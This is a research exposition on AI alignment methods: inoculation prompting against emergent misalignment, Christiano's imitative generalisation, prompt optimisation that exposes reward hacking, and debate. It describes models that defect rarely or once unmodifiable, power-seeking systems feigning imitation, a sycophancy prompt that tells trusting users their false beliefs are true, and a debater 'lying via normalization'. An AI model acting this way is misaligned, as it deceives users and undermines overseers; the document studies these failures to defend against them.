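Tan and colleagues think that the instruction makes the training answers less surprising, which reduces the pressure to change the model's behaviour everywhere. On their account, the educational control works the same way, because a request for insecure code also makes insecure code in the answer less surprising. They tested whether the model must already associate the instruction with the behaviour. They trained a model to answer in Spanish whenever the prompt said "You are Bob." After that, "You are Bob" worked as an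 inoculation against Spanish, which it had not done before. A second name, Alice, which they had linked to capital letters, worked much less well.

This fits the three assistants to some extent. Suppose an instruction raised the chance that a helpful assistant writes insecure code from 2% to 40%. Each example would then multiply the odds of the malicious description by 2 instead of 40, so the malicious description would overtake the helpful one after 30 examples rather than six. If the instruction raised the chance to 80%, the malicious description would never catch up. A separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers et al., 2025) found that instructions that draw out more of the bad behaviour before training protect better. Developers can therefore choose between instructions without training a model on each.

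But a strictly Bayesian learner with 6,000 examples would need an instruction that explains the behaviour almost perfectly, and real instructions don't seem to. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that its inoculation prompts for emergent misalignment often failed to produce bad behaviour in the model before fine-tuning, possibly because the model refused harmful requests. This doesn't refute the account by Tan and colleagues, because an instruction can make a harmful answer more probable without making it common. They say a more complete explanation is still needed.

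Inoculation can also leave a model that is still misaligned when its prompt contains a trigger. Dubiński and colleagues found that the inoculation prompt brought the misalignment back, as did innocent prompts of a similar form, including some with the opposite meaning. The problem was smaller, but still present, when the model had generated its own training answers or when the answers included reasoning. These conditions are closer to Anthropic's production training, where the company has inoculated models by telling them that reward hacking is allowed. Dubiński and colleagues still think inoculation may be worth using, since it lowers the rate of bad behaviour even when a trigger is present. They caution that developers should not treat a test that finds no misalignment as proof of alignment.

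Both interventions adjust the implicit prior indirectly. The documents about well-behaved AI change the weights from which fine-tuning starts, and therefore which behaviours are easy to learn next. Inoculation leaves those starting weights alone but changes which explanation of the examples is easiest to learn from them. In both cases, developers never specify how probable the malicious description should be relative to the narrow one, and they can't look up that probability in the finished model. They have to choose some text, train on it and test the result. Small choices can have effects that are hard to foresee. Tan and colleagues found that instructions containing the word "malice" almost completely prevented emergent misalignment from insecure code, while instructions that only mentioned being "evil" worked somewhat less well.

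## Learning a human prior: the procedure

Adding an inoculation prompt or documents about well-behaved AI changes a network's implicit prior, but that prior still determines how the model handles questions unlike its training data. Christiano proposes in *Learning the prior* that people's judgement should determine this instead. Barnes calls the proposal imitative generalisation. The procedure still uses networks, but only to imitate people, and only on questions from the same source as the ones the people answered.

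### From one forecaster to a network

Christiano starts with two easier problems. In the first, $D$ is a short list of past questions with their outcomes, and $D^*$ is a short list of questions about the coming years. A person can solve this without machine learning by reading all of $D$, learning what they can from it, and forecasting the answer to each question in $D^*$.

Now suppose that $D^*$ contains a million questions while $D$ is still short enough to read. People who have read $D$ forecast a random sample of 10,000 questions from $D^*$, and a network learns to predict their forecasts. It then forecasts the other 990,000. The forecasters have already worked out what the past implies about the future, so the network only has to imitate them. Because the 10,000 questions are a random sample of $D^*$, people can hold back some of the forecasts from training and use them to estimate how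 well the network imitates the forecasters on the remaining questions. The same method works if $D$ is long but only a small part of it is relevant to each question.

### Notes that replace the data

The full procedure is for a $D$ too large for anyone to read. $D$ might contain billions of examples, while the forecasters have time for only a few pages. Christiano proposes searching for the few pages that would help them most, which he calls $Z$. These might contain some methods for extrapolating trends, a few background assumptions and estimates of many quantities.

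Barnes adds in the AXRP interview that the only argument for much of this knowledge is that it fits the data. For example, someone may know from experience that a certain kind of physics problem is easier to solve with conservation of energy than by working out the forces. They could convince a doubter only by going through all the problems they had tried. The procedure goes through the data once and records the lesson in $Z$.

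For any candidate $Z$, people make two kinds of judgement. $\mathrm{Prior}(Z)$ is how probable they find $Z$ before seeing $D$. $P(y\mid x,Z)$ is the probability they would give to answer $y$ to question $x$ if they took everything in $Z$ to be true. The search looks for the $Z$ that maximises

$$\log \mathrm{Prior}(Z)+\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\log P(y\mid x,Z).$$

The first term rewards notes that people find plausible, and the second rewards notes that would have led people to the right answers in $D$. People only have to think about one question at a time.

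People still could not do all of this themselves. At ten seconds per judgement, scoring a single candidate on a billion examples would take about 1,400 working years. Networks therefore learn to predict the judgements from a sample. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* sets out the training in four steps:

1. People judge how plausible some candidate $Z$s are, and how plausible various answers to questions in $D$ would be if each $Z$ were true. One network learns to predict the first kind of judgement and another learns to predict the second.
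2. A search uses the two networks to look for the $Z$ with the highest total score.
3. As the search reaches new candidates, people judge some of those as well, and the networks train on the new judgements.
4. People take the winning notes, $Z^*$, and use them to answer a random sample of questions from $D^*$. A network learns from these answers and then answers the rest.

The correct answers in $D$ are used only to score $Z$. In the comments on *Learning the prior*, Charlie Steiner asked what would stop the second network from storing facts about the world in its own weights, making the readable notes irrelevant. Christiano replied that training would not reward this. The network is trained to match what a person would say given $Z$, even when the person is wrong. A fact about $D$ can raise the score only if it is in $Z$, where the person would use it.

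### A guide to huskies

In the husky example, $Z$ is a guide to dog breeds. One candidate, the wolf guide, identifies huskies by their wolf-like appearance, and another, the snow guide, by the snow in the photograph.

Suppose $D$ has 1,000 photographs, and labellers following either guide give the correct label a probability of 99% for each one. The second term of the score is then $1000\log 0.99$, or about −10.05, for both guides. But the labellers expect the name of a breed to refer to the animal, not the weather. If they find the wolf guide 1,000 times as probable as the snow guide, the wolf guide's total score is higher by $\log 1000$, or about 6.9.

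The labellers then use the wolf guide to label a random sample of $D^*$. Some of these photographs show huskies on grass, which the guide leads them to label as huskies. The final network trains on these labels. A single label for a husky on grass was enough to correct the two-weight model, and the procedure produces such labels without anyone who already knows the breeds.

### Which steps are IID

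A network does three jobs in this procedure:

| What the network predicts | What it trains on | Where people use it |
|---|---|---|
| How plausible people find a guide | Judgements of a sample of guides from the search | Other guides from the search |
| Which label people would give, following a guide, to a photograph in $D$ | Judgements of a sample of $D$ | The rest of $D$ |
| Which label people would give, following $Z^*$, to a photograph in $D^*$ | Judgements of a sample of $D^*$ | The rest of $D^*$ |

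In each row, the training examples can be a random sample of the cases the network will face. The first two rows need the repeated judgements of step 3, because the search keeps moving to guides unlike the earlier ones. The table omits the step from $D$ to $D^*$, which people take themselves when they apply the guide to dogs on grass.

This would be easy to undo by accident. One reader of *Learning the prior* described a version in which a network learned to imitate people on $D$ and then ran on $D^*$. Christiano replied that one should never do this and doesn't need to. Either separate networks should handle the two sets, or one network should train on samples of both.

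IID training does not completely remove the network's own bias. Another reader pointed out that two different architectures trained on the same human answers would almost surely differ a little in their predictions. A third asked whether an image classifier made this way would still be vulnerable to adversarial examples (images altered slightly to cause a mistake), and Christiano said it would. Ordinary image classifiers already imitate human labels on IID data, and they are vulnerable.

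### When the result is a Bayesian update

The objective comes from Bayes' rule. As *Notes on Learning the Prior* shows, if the examples in $D$ are independent once $Z$ is fixed, then

$$\log P(Z\mid D)=\log \mathrm{Prior}(Z)+\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\log P(y\mid x,Z)-\log P(D).$$

The last term is the same for every $Z$, so the $Z$ with the highest score is the one that the same people would find most probable if they could update on all of $D$. This holds only if their judgements are coherent. For example, they must give the same $Z$ the same probability however someone asks about it, and their probabilities for the possible answers to a question must add up to 1.

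Keeping only the most probable $Z$ can lose important information. Suppose that after updating on $D$, three guides have probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%. The first implies that a certain dog in $D^*$ is a husky, and the other two imply that it isn't. If we keep only the first guide, we label the dog a husky, even though the full posterior gives a 60% probability that it isn't.

Christiano and Barnes both want to avoid this. Christiano says that $Z$ should represent a full posterior, so it could include a statement that some quantity is equally likely to be anywhere between 2 and 3. *Notes on Learning the Prior* finds the proposal ambiguous on this point, since Christiano also describes $Z^*$ as the set of assumptions that works best on the historical data, and concrete versions seem to produce only a single best $Z$.

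The mathematics does allow for a full posterior. Let $Z$ be a distribution that gives each hypothesis $h$ the probability $Z(h)$, and replace the first term of the objective with a penalty for moving away from the prior, as Christiano suggests. The score becomes

$$\sum_h Z(h)\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\log P(y\mid x,h)-\mathrm{KL}(Z\,\|\,\mathrm{Prior}).$$

This equals $\log P(D)$ minus the KL divergence of $Z$ from the true posterior, so it is highest when $Z$ is the true posterior. Barnes's claim that the procedure matches a correct Bayesian update on all of $D$ therefore holds exactly.

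The formula averages the *logarithms* of the probabilities that different hypotheses give to an answer, but a person who is unsure between two hypotheses would naturally report the average of the probabilities themselves. Suppose two hypotheses start out equally likely, and the correct answer to one example has a probability of 90% on the first hypothesis and 10% on the second. Bayes' rule raises the first hypothesis to 90%, but if people report plain averages, the score is highest when $Z$ gives it only about 76%. Sensible answers to individual questions can therefore produce the wrong update unless the procedure's designers take this into account.

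### Two wrong labels

The wolf guide won because the labellers found it more plausible and $D$ had nothing against it. Now suppose that $D$ also contains two photographs of poodles on snow, and that someone has labelled both as huskies by mistake. Labellers following the wolf guide give each of these labels a probability of 1%. Those following the snow guide give it 99%. Each mistake therefore multiplies the odds against the wolf guide by 99, and two multiply them by 9,801. The prior odds of 1,000 to 1 become

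$$\frac{1000}{99^2}\approx\frac{1}{9.8},$$

so the snow guide wins by about 10 to 1. The labellers then go on to use it for $D^*$, even though they found it absurd.

This isn't an error in the arithmetic. If people really believed that only 1% of labels were wrong and that mistakes were independent, then two such labels should change their minds. The result depends heavily on whether that belief is right:

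| Share of wrong labels that people allow for | Factor for each mistake | Odds after two mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 999 | About 1,000 to 1 for the snow guide |
| 1% | 99 | 9.8 to 1 for the snow guide |
| 5% | 19 | 2.8 to 1 for the wolf guide |
| 10% | 9 | 12 to 1 for the wolf guide |

Whether the mistakes are independent matters as much. If one careless person mislabelled both poodles because of the snow, the second mistake adds almost no evidence. Counting the two mistakes as one leaves the wolf guide ahead by about 10 to 1. But the objective adds up the examples one by one, and someone who sees a single photograph at a time can't notice that two mistakes have the same cause.

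The mistakes do so much damage partly because $D$ has no other photographs on which the guides disagree. Two correctly labelled poodles on snow would cancel the mistakes and restore the odds to 1,000 to 1. So random mistakes are a problem mainly where informative examples are scarce, but systematic mistakes can make the wrong guide more probable however large $D$ is.

In the AXRP interview, Barnes says that mistakes in the training data are a reason to distrust ordinary machine learning, because they favour something like the instrumental policy. Imitative generalisation has the same weakness. A guide containing the instruction "label each photograph as the people who made $D$ would have done" would fit every mistake, and enough mistakes would outweigh any finite prior against it. But with imitative generalisation, people could read that instruction in the guide and see what had happened.

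A large $D$ also magnifies small errors in the networks that imitate people. Suppose the second network overstates the probability of each correct label under the snow guide by one part in 100,000. A test on a few thousand judgements would not detect this error. Over a million photographs, it multiplies the odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, more than enough to overcome a prior of 1,000 to 1. The search also favours guides that the networks score too highly, as with the 2,000 worthless plans. The new judgements in step 3 should correct the larger errors, but they would have to be very precise to correct one this small.

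### Failures too rare to show up in training

Even if the procedure finds the right $Z^*$, the final network may not imitate people on every question. Kokotajlo made this objection to the last step with his example of a model that gives a catastrophic answer once in every $10N$ questions. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger agreed in the same discussion of *Learning the prior*. He wrote that training on real samples from $D^*$ ensures good behaviour in the limit of unlimited data, but that training on a finite amount can still produce a deceptive model that defects some percentage of the time.

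If people check 10,000 random answers and find no failures, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.03%, or 300 failures in a million answers. That rate may be acceptable when identifying dog breeds, but not if a single failure could do irreversible harm.

Christiano concedes the point, but argues that without something like $Z^*$, "you weren't even in the game". One way to deal with rare failures is adversarial training, in which people search for questions that make a model fail and then train it on those. But they have to recognise a failure when they find one, and on $D^*$ they can't do that without knowing what $D$ implies. Christiano wanted to reduce strange generalisation to the ordinary problem of making a model robust. That seems to be what the procedure would achieve if it worked, but a large part of the safety problem would remain.

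He also concedes that in the real world, the questions will change between training and use. *Notes on Learning the Prior* describes a more worrying version. A model might learn to keep track of time, or to tell when people can no longer modify it, and no random sample of earlier questions would contain that situation. People can reduce this risk by continuing to check random answers after they start using the model. They can do this because they still have $Z^*$, but a check made after a catastrophic answer would be too late to prevent the harm.

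### A model that imitates for its own reasons

*Notes on Learning the Prior* quotes and endorses an objection from Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher. The procedure rewards a system for generalising as people do, but a power-seeking system could earn the same reward by imitating people for as long as that helped it gain power.

A reader of *Learning the prior* asked how, even in principle, a process that starts from an unsafe prior could produce a safe one. If the networks' implicit prior favoured an agent with its own aims, that agent could also influence the choice of $Z$, and would try to make the result look safe to anyone who inspected it.

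How serious this is depends on how much of the process people can check. An agent inside the first two networks could give a high score to a guide that served its aims. But people judge the leading candidates in step 3 and read the winner in step 4, so they have two chances to reject a bad guide that is short enough to understand. An agent inside the final network has to match people's answers on random samples of $D^*$, so it could cause only the rare failures discussed above. In ordinary training, it could be wrong about every question in $D^*$ without anyone finding out. The procedure therefore makes hidden aims harder to act on but doesn't prevent them from arising. If researchers found a general way to prevent them, they would have less need for a human prior.

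### What the search would cost

Developers would have little reason to use the procedure if ordinary training gave them a better model for less money. Christiano writes that finding $Z^*$ has to be nearly as easy as fitting a network directly to $D$, and that it seems harder, for three reasons. Good notes may be harder to find than good weights. A network that predicts people's answers under any $Z$ has more to learn than one that only predicts answers. And the notes and the network have to improve together, since the search for notes relies on the network's predictions, and those predictions have to stay accurate as the search reaches new notes.

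He has partial answers. The network needs to be accurate only for notes similar to the current $Z$, which may not be much harder than learning without any notes. People could also guide the search by suggesting changes to $Z$, and a network could learn to suggest similar ones. In the AXRP interview, Barnes also suggests having people demonstrate changes that make $Z$ more plausible or help it fit the data better.

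The final network may also perform worse than an ordinary one. It imitates people who have read a few pages, and Christiano expects such people to do worse than someone who had spent years practising on $D$. An ordinary network gets that practice. Barnes adds in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* that the procedure is easiest to analyse if networks can learn to imitate most human behaviour from IID examples. If they can't, the network's limits will partly determine how it generalises, and the prior will be only partly human.

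Neither Christiano nor Barnes claims to have solved these problems. In 2020, Christiano was very excited about the approach and fairly optimistic that researchers could solve the machine-learning problems, but he wrote that his post was nowhere near a convincing argument that the approach was feasible. Barnes was more cautious in April 2021, saying that they had nothing in mind that seemed likely to work, only versions that would do roughly the right thing but were completely impractical. She was also unsure whether one of the changes needed to make the procedure practical would "actually break everything".

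### Whose prior?

People are not especially good at judging what is probable before they see the data. If all the labellers share a false belief and $D$ doesn't contradict it, the procedure will carry that belief over to $D^*$. Christiano sets this problem aside at first, treating the person as an oracle for a reasonable prior so that he can study the search. He says that later work will have to drop that assumption.

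The most direct reply is that nobody has a better prior. An argument that people's judgement is biased in some area itself relies on people's judgement, and people can take it into account when they score $Z$. If they think that a network's implicit prior is more reliable than their own for some kind of question, they can give high scores to notes that defer to the network. This only works for biases that people know about, and it assumes that they can tell when a network's prior is more reliable than theirs.

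Even in science, people need good priors, because many theories fit the experimental data equally well. Experiments have overturned many beliefs that once seemed obvious, but they did so by adding data, which the second term of the objective already includes.

People also disagree with one another. Suppose one labeller favours the wolf guide by 1,000 to 1, and another favours the snow guide by the same odds. Three correctly labelled photographs of poodles on snow would multiply the odds for the wolf guide by $99^3$, or about 970,000. The second labeller would then favour the wolf guide by about 970 to 1, and the two would agree in practice. Without such photographs, they would choose different guides and label every husky on grass differently, however many huskies on snow they had seen.

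The procedure can't settle a disagreement like this, so somebody has to decide whose judgements to use or how to combine them. For example, averaging the two labellers' log odds would leave the guides exactly tied. But people can at least find the disagreement by running the procedure with each labeller's prior and comparing the two guides. They can then look for photographs that would resolve it.

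## Writing down and scoring what has been learned

A labeller can read a guide to dog breeds in a few minutes and judge whether it makes sense. For harder tasks, the notes $Z$ would have to record everything useful that a large network could learn from $D$, in a form that people can apply to new questions and check for plausibility. Barnes calls choosing this form a core difficulty of imitative generalisation. She and Christiano considered three main candidates.

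### Text, annotated networks and libraries

The simplest candidate is text, and *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* lists three problems with it. A long text would take too long to read, and it contains far more than a person needs for any one question. Searching for a good text is also hard, because words can't be adjusted by tiny amounts in whichever direction improves the score, as weights can in training. Barnes thinks the biggest problem is that words may be an inefficient way to convey some kinds of knowledge. Even for dog breeds, showing people examples probably works better than describing the breeds. A blind labeller would need a text that explained how to find edges and shapes by calculating with individual pixels, and sighted people might not be much better off with a subject like protein folding.

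The second candidate is a neural network with written annotations. One annotation might be that a certain neuron responds to dog ears, and another that the final neuron signals a husky. The search adjusts the weights and the annotations together. A labeller who accepts the annotations can run the network on a photograph and see which features it detects, without knowing how it detects them. This would help the blind labeller a great deal. The annotations could also be much shorter than a complete text.

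The annotations can be false, however. A network whose final neuron detects snow would fit $D$ just as well if that neuron were annotated "husky detector". People judging plausibility therefore have to consider the network's structure as well as the words. Someone who saw that the snow detector could activate the "husky detector" without any contribution from ears, tail or coat could reject the annotation. This is easy in the two-weight model because somebody has already labelled the features as shape and snow, so the weights $(0,1)$ clearly use snow alone. Barnes doesn't know what annotations would let a person understand a large network well enough to make this check.

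The third candidate is a text too long for anyone to read, which another model supplies in pieces. Christiano imagined a library, or trillions of words, with a model that outputs any word of it on request. Two models could debate what to predict about a photograph, assuming everything in the library is true, and the person judging would read only the passages they cited. *Notes on Learning the Prior* compares this to answering each question after a few hours with Wikipedia. Christiano doubted that one long string of words would work and preferred a tree in which each object leads to slightly simpler ones, until they are simple enough for a person to read.

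### Notes as large as the network

About a year later, Christiano wrote in a comment that he had moved away from the idea of a huge $Z$ supplied by another model. *Notes on Learning the Prior* quotes him as now expecting $Z$ to reflect "something more like the structure of the unaligned neural network", meaning the network that developers would get by ordinary training on $D$. He reasoned that this network's weights are already a compressed record of what can be learned from $D$, and that $Z$ only has to match that record to be competitive. He therefore expected $Z$ and the weights to be about the same size. He also worried that this might only restate the original problem, since people would now have to understand something that looked a lot like the weights.

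A person reading one weight per second would take nearly 1,000 working years to get through a network with 7 billion weights. Christiano set this problem aside for the time being and considered people with as much time as they needed. There would be no point in making the procedure faster if it didn't work even for them.

Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher at DeepMind, came to a similar view in notes from January 2021, which Evan Hubinger published in 2022 as *Learning the smooth prior*. Irving wanted $Z$ to be a network that generates statements, preferably with probabilities attached, and that people can ask what its terms mean. He thought the likely endpoint was "z-is-weights", where the network's weights are themselves $Z$ and a statement is put into words only when somebody asks for it.

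This brings the proposal close to interpretability research, which tries to work out what the parts of a trained network compute. Barnes compares it with Microscope AI, an idea that *Notes on Learning the Prior* credits to the interpretability researcher Chris Olah. In Microscope AI, people train a network, study what it has learned, and use that knowledge themselves without using the network's outputs. OpenAI's Microscope, a collection of visualisations of the neurons in several image networks, is a small example. According to Barnes, the team that made it learned a lot from it about identifying dog breeds. Both proposals need a form of the network's knowledge that people can understand, which may not exist.

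In Microscope AI, people inspect a network after the implicit prior has determined which one is found, whereas in imitative generalisation their judgement affects which network the search finds. This difference could shrink in practice. Barnes suggests starting the search from a network already trained on $D$, because it will contain useful features. If the search then stayed near its starting point, as gradient descent did in the two-weight model, it would keep much of the implicit prior that the procedure is supposed to replace.

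### Optimising a prompt instead of weights

Researchers can use language models to test a simple version of learning in words. Developers usually give a model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that it receives before each task. They can improve its performance by changing this text without changing the model's weights. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) introduce one method for doing this in *GEPA*, and argue that language is often a much richer medium for learning than reinforcement learning, which can need thousands of attempts to learn a new task.

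Biddulph and Carroll used this method in *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* (2026) to test whether a model's reward hacking would show up in the text of the prompt. One language model, the executor, attempts many training examples under the current prompt, and a reward function scores its answers. A second model, the optimiser, reads the examples, answers and scores, and writes a better prompt. The process repeats, keeping the prompts that score highest. Since no weights change, anything learned has to be in the prompt.

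They tried it in three settings, each with a reward that they had deliberately made exploitable:

- In Hinted MMLU, half of a set of multiple-choice questions contained a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, and the executor earned reward for following the hint.
- In Targeted Sycophancy, simulated users described mistaken beliefs. The executor earned reward for agreeing with users who had followed AI advice uncritically in the past, but not for agreeing with sceptical users.
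- In Word Chain, the executor linked words through familiar phrases (rock, roll, dice) and then criticised its own chain. The grader read the criticism, so it paid to claim that there were no flaws.

For comparison, they trained models by reinforcement learning on the same rewards and read their chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. In all three settings, prompts that led to frequent hacking described the exploit in "a significant majority of cases", while the chains of thought of models that hacked at similar rates mentioned it less consistently. One prompt for Targeted Sycophancy laid out the whole procedure: check the user's history, tell sceptics that there is no scientific evidence for their suspicion, and tell trusting users that it is true. The models trained by reinforcement learning sometimes admitted in their reasoning that they did not believe the user,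 but they very rarely mentioned that the answer depended on the user's trust.

The settings in this comparison favour the prompts. Biddulph and Carroll chose tasks in which a model can exploit the reward without reasoning in writing, so the exploit was less likely to appear in a chain of thought. They note that hacking in programming tasks usually takes planning and is easier to see in the chain of thought. But prompts also have a real advantage because the prompt causes the new behaviour, whereas a chain of thought can leave out anything the model can decide without it.

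They then had a language model delete the instructions that described the exploit and keep the rest. In general, the flawed reward fell, performance on the intended task rose, and hacking became less common. The optimised prompts had also contained some useful advice, which remained after the deletion.

In a few cases, hacking fell but didn't stop, because lines that looked harmless still encouraged it. One such line described the executor as "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script", and made it copy the hinted answer more often when the hint looked like a grading script. Another told the executor to use words like "quantum" and "surveillance", which tended to make it confirm users' delusions. Biddulph and Carroll think a careful human reader could probably catch lines like these.

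In two of the three settings, no prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did. Biddulph and Carroll suggest that some strategies may be hard to put into words, which was also Barnes's main worry about text. All three rewards were exploitable, so part of the gap may reflect less exploitation rather than less skill. Biddulph and Carroll narrowed the gap by showing the optimiser examples from a model already trained with reinforcement learning. This helped even when they left out that model's reasoning.

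The experiment differs from imitative generalisation in two ways. First, the executor is a language model rather than a person, so the model's implicit prior still determines how it interprets the prompt, and the prompt doesn't have to mention anything the executor already does. In an early version of Word Chain, the executor often skipped the self-criticism even before any optimisation, so the optimised prompt did not necessarily mention this exploit. Second, nobody scored the prompts for plausibility during the search. The only judgement was a veto on particular lines afterwards. Enough data can outweigh the prior in Christiano's objective but not a veto, though a veto can only remove lines that somebody recognises as bad.

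The prompts stayed readable because a language model wrote them. Methods that search directly over tokens can produce strings that look random. *BayesPrompt* (2026) treats the search as Bayesian inference and concludes that a prior over the text is essential to keep the learned prompts fluent. In one example, the original question was who has won the most Wimbledon singles titles, and the answer was Roger Federer. A search without a prior produced a jumble of word fragments. With a prior, the method found "who won the world's best men's player award in 2018 tennis wikipedia page". This is readable but is a different question, so a prior that favours fluent text does not remove the need to judge whether the text is right.

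Readable prompts don't remove the pressure to exploit a reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares reward hacking that comes from changing weights, editing prompts and selecting among several answers. Researchers can calculate some properties of selection exactly, but the paper does not assume that the resulting guarantees extend to editing prompts.

### A prior fitted to people's judgements

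*Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (Ellis, 2023) estimated a human prior, which the prompt experiments lack, and used it to weigh hypotheses written in English. Its first test was the Number Game, in which people see a few numbers that belong to a hidden concept and rate how likely other numbers are to belong to it. After seeing only 16, people gave 64 a chance of about 50%. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they were almost certain that the other powers of two belonged. They still thought that 24 might belong, but not 23.

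In Ellis's model, a language model reads the examples and proposes up to 100 concepts, such as "powers of two". It then translates each concept into a short program that lists its members between 1 and 100. Bayes' rule gives each concept $C$ a weight. Apart from a small allowance for noise, a concept with $|C|$ members gives each example a probability of $1/|C|$. The probability that a new number belongs is the share of the total weight held by the concepts that contain it. The model therefore keeps many hypotheses instead of only the most probable one.

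Comparing three concepts shows what the prior contributes. There are 50 even numbers up to 100 and seven powers of two (counting 1), so the four examples are $(50/7)^4$, or about 2,600, times as probable if the concept is "powers of two" as if it is "even numbers". But "the numbers 2, 8, 16 and 64" has only four members and fits better still, by a factor of $(7/4)^4$, or about 9.4. People don't take this last concept seriously despite its better fit. To match their judgement, the model needs a prior that makes "powers of two" much more than 9.4 times as probable as this last concept.

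Ellis tried two priors. The first was the probability that a small pretrained language model gives to the sentence, and it matched people's ratings reasonably well. The second turned each sentence into a list $\phi(C)$ of 384 numbers and set

$$p_\theta(C)\;\propto\;e^{\theta\cdot\phi(C)},$$

with the weights $\theta$ chosen so that the model's predictions matched people's ratings. This gave a very close match to ratings that Ellis had left out of the fitting. When the hypotheses were in Python instead of English, the match was much worse, even with a fitted prior. So the form of the notes affected how human the generalisation was. GPT-4, a leading model at the time, gave ratings that were very different from people's when asked directly. Ellis points out that this doesn't make GPT-4 wrong, because the Number Game has no correct answers.

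This method looks for a prior that would make the model generalise as people do, so it doesn't need to ask them how plausible a hypothesis is, a question they tend to answer badly. The evidence is narrow because the ratings were averages over eight people. Ellis also covers only abstract concepts and explicitly excludes those that depend on perception, such as "dog". The fitted prior is only partly open to inspection, since anyone can look up a concept's score but the reasons for it lie in 384 fitted weights.

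### A thousand statements that are each probably true

Each of Ellis's hypotheses is a single short description. If $Z$ contains many statements, its prior probability is the probability that all of them are true, and this can be small even when each statement is almost certain. *Notes on Learning the Prior* makes this point about large sets of independent statements. If there are 1,000 of them and each is 99% likely, the probability that they are all true is

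$$0.99^{1000}\approx0.00004.$$

If the 1,000 statements all express the same fact in different words, the probability is 0.99. The score depends on the logarithm of this probability, which differs by about 10 between the two cases. In the husky example, the wolf guide beat the snow guide by only 6.9. Someone who misjudged how the statements in a guide depend on one another could therefore choose the wrong guide, even if they judged every statement correctly.

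People don't have to give absolute probabilities. Barnes thinks that asking for them directly would be unreasonable, and would have people compare pairs of candidates instead. This helps less than one might hope. Suppose that two candidates share a large set of statements $R$ and differ in one, which is $a$ in the first and $b$ in the second. Then

$$\frac{\mathrm{Prior}(R,a)}{\mathrm{Prior}(R,b)}=\frac{P(a\mid R)}{P(b\mid R)}.$$

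The probability of $R$ cancels, but people still have to judge $a$ and $b$ given everything in $R$, which they can't read.

Since people can think about only a few statements at a time, Irving considered whether the probability of the whole could be computed from the probabilities of small sets. He called this the $n$-way assumption, where $n$ is the size of the sets. *Notes on Learning the Prior* shows with a four-sided die that it can't be literally true for pairs. Each statement in the first two rows below is that the roll is one of two numbers:

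| Three statements | Each one | Each pair | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2}, {1,3}, {1,4} | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| {1,2}, {1,3}, {2,3} | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Three separate coins land heads | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 |

In the first row, a roll of 1 makes all three statements true, but in the second, every roll makes at least one of them false. Someone who knew only the first two columns of probabilities could not tell the rows apart.

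Ordinary statements can follow the same pattern as the second row. "Every husky has pointed ears", "this dog is a husky" and "this dog has floppy ears" cannot all be true, although any two of them can. Checking triples as well as pairs would catch this case, but similar examples exist with any number of statements.

### From huskies to tomatoes

Irving argues that if a neural network generates the statements in $Z$, they won't fall into small groups with strong connections inside each group and almost none between groups. Without such groups, people can't judge one group at a time and multiply the results. Neural networks usually represent sentences as points in a continuous space, so one can move gradually from one sentence to another. Irving imagines a path that starts with "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf". The next sentence ends with "very similar to a wolf"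 instead, the one after that changes "large" to "big", and the path eventually reaches "Tomatoes are usually red".

Suppose each statement has a probability of 0.9. The first four mean nearly the same thing, so the probability that all four are true is also about 0.9. Adding the one about tomatoes lowers it to about 0.81, because tomatoes have nothing to do with huskies. But the subject changes gradually along the path, so any boundary between groups would be arbitrary. Each statement also has too many similar statements to fit in a small group.

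The choice of boundaries can make an enormous difference. Take 100 statements along the path, and suppose that each depends directly only on the one before it, with a correlation of 0.95 between neighbours. The first and last are then almost independent. We can calculate the true probability that all 100 hold and compare it with what people would get by dividing them into groups:

| How people treat the 100 statements | Probability that all are true |
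|---|---|
| As 100 independent statements | 0.00003 |
| As 20 groups of 5 | 0.12 |
| As 10 groups of 10 | 0.35 |
| As one group | 0.9 |
| Correctly, as a chain | 0.55 |

The last row may also explain why Irving kept some hope for the $n$-way assumption. In a chain like this, the probabilities of neighbouring pairs are enough to calculate the answer exactly, even though there are no separate groups. Irving hoped that people could choose statements that similarly isolate the dependence in a space with many dimensions, though he acknowledged that this idea was vague.

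The smooth path has some experimental support. *Notes on Learning the Prior* describes how Bowman and others interpolated between pairs of sentences inside a language model. The sentences in between were almost always grammatical, and neighbouring ones often shared a topic. But sometimes the meaning flipped, as when "i can't do it" came just before "i can do it". A $Z$ that asserted both would have a prior probability of zero. Attaching a probability to each statement would avoid this, but would make it more complicated to score $Z$ as a whole.

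### What debate could add

Rohin Shah thought that ordinary debate might solve the scoring problem. In debate, a proposed method for supervising capable AI systems, two models argue for different answers and a person decides which is right. Suppose that the first model gives $Z$ a probability of $10^{-30}$, made up of $10^{-13}$ for the first half and $10^{-17}$ for the second half given the first. The second model gives the first half the same probability but the second half $10^{-11}$, for a total of $10^{-24}$. Since they disagree about the second half, the models divide it in two and compare their probabilities again. Even if $Z$ had a million statements, about 20 divisions would leave the person only one to judge, such as "a husky is a type of dog".

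Irving objected that the person at the end sees one or two statements, so the method seems to assume that the probabilities of pairs determine the whole. Shah replied that the last question is how probable one statement is given all the others, and that this would need further debate, in which the models could quote from the rest of $Z$. He saw no reason for this to be harder than other debates about a large body of text. Irving answered that debate can work for some questions and not others. Neither could say what these further debates would look like, and Irving took this as some evidence that a method people can check may not exist, or would at least take work to find.

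In the second row of the die example's table, a dishonest model could cite the probabilities of all the pairs as evidence that the three statements are probably compatible. An honest opponent could answer by showing the person all three together. If the contradiction needed 1,000 statements, there might be no answer short enough for a person to follow. A dishonest model could also pick statements that seem independent but aren't, and argue that $Z$ is much less probable than it is.

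Irving describes another strategy, which he calls "lie via normalization". Suppose that some quantity must fall into exactly one of 100 ranges, and a model gives a probability of 5% for whichever range people ask about. These probabilities add up to 500%, which is impossible. But in a debate with room for only ten ranges, they would add up to 50%, and nothing would seem wrong. To detect this, people would have to ask about ranges chosen at random from all 100 and estimate the total. Irving thinks that learning the prior, if it worked, would have to include a check of this kind, which ordinary debate doesn't include.

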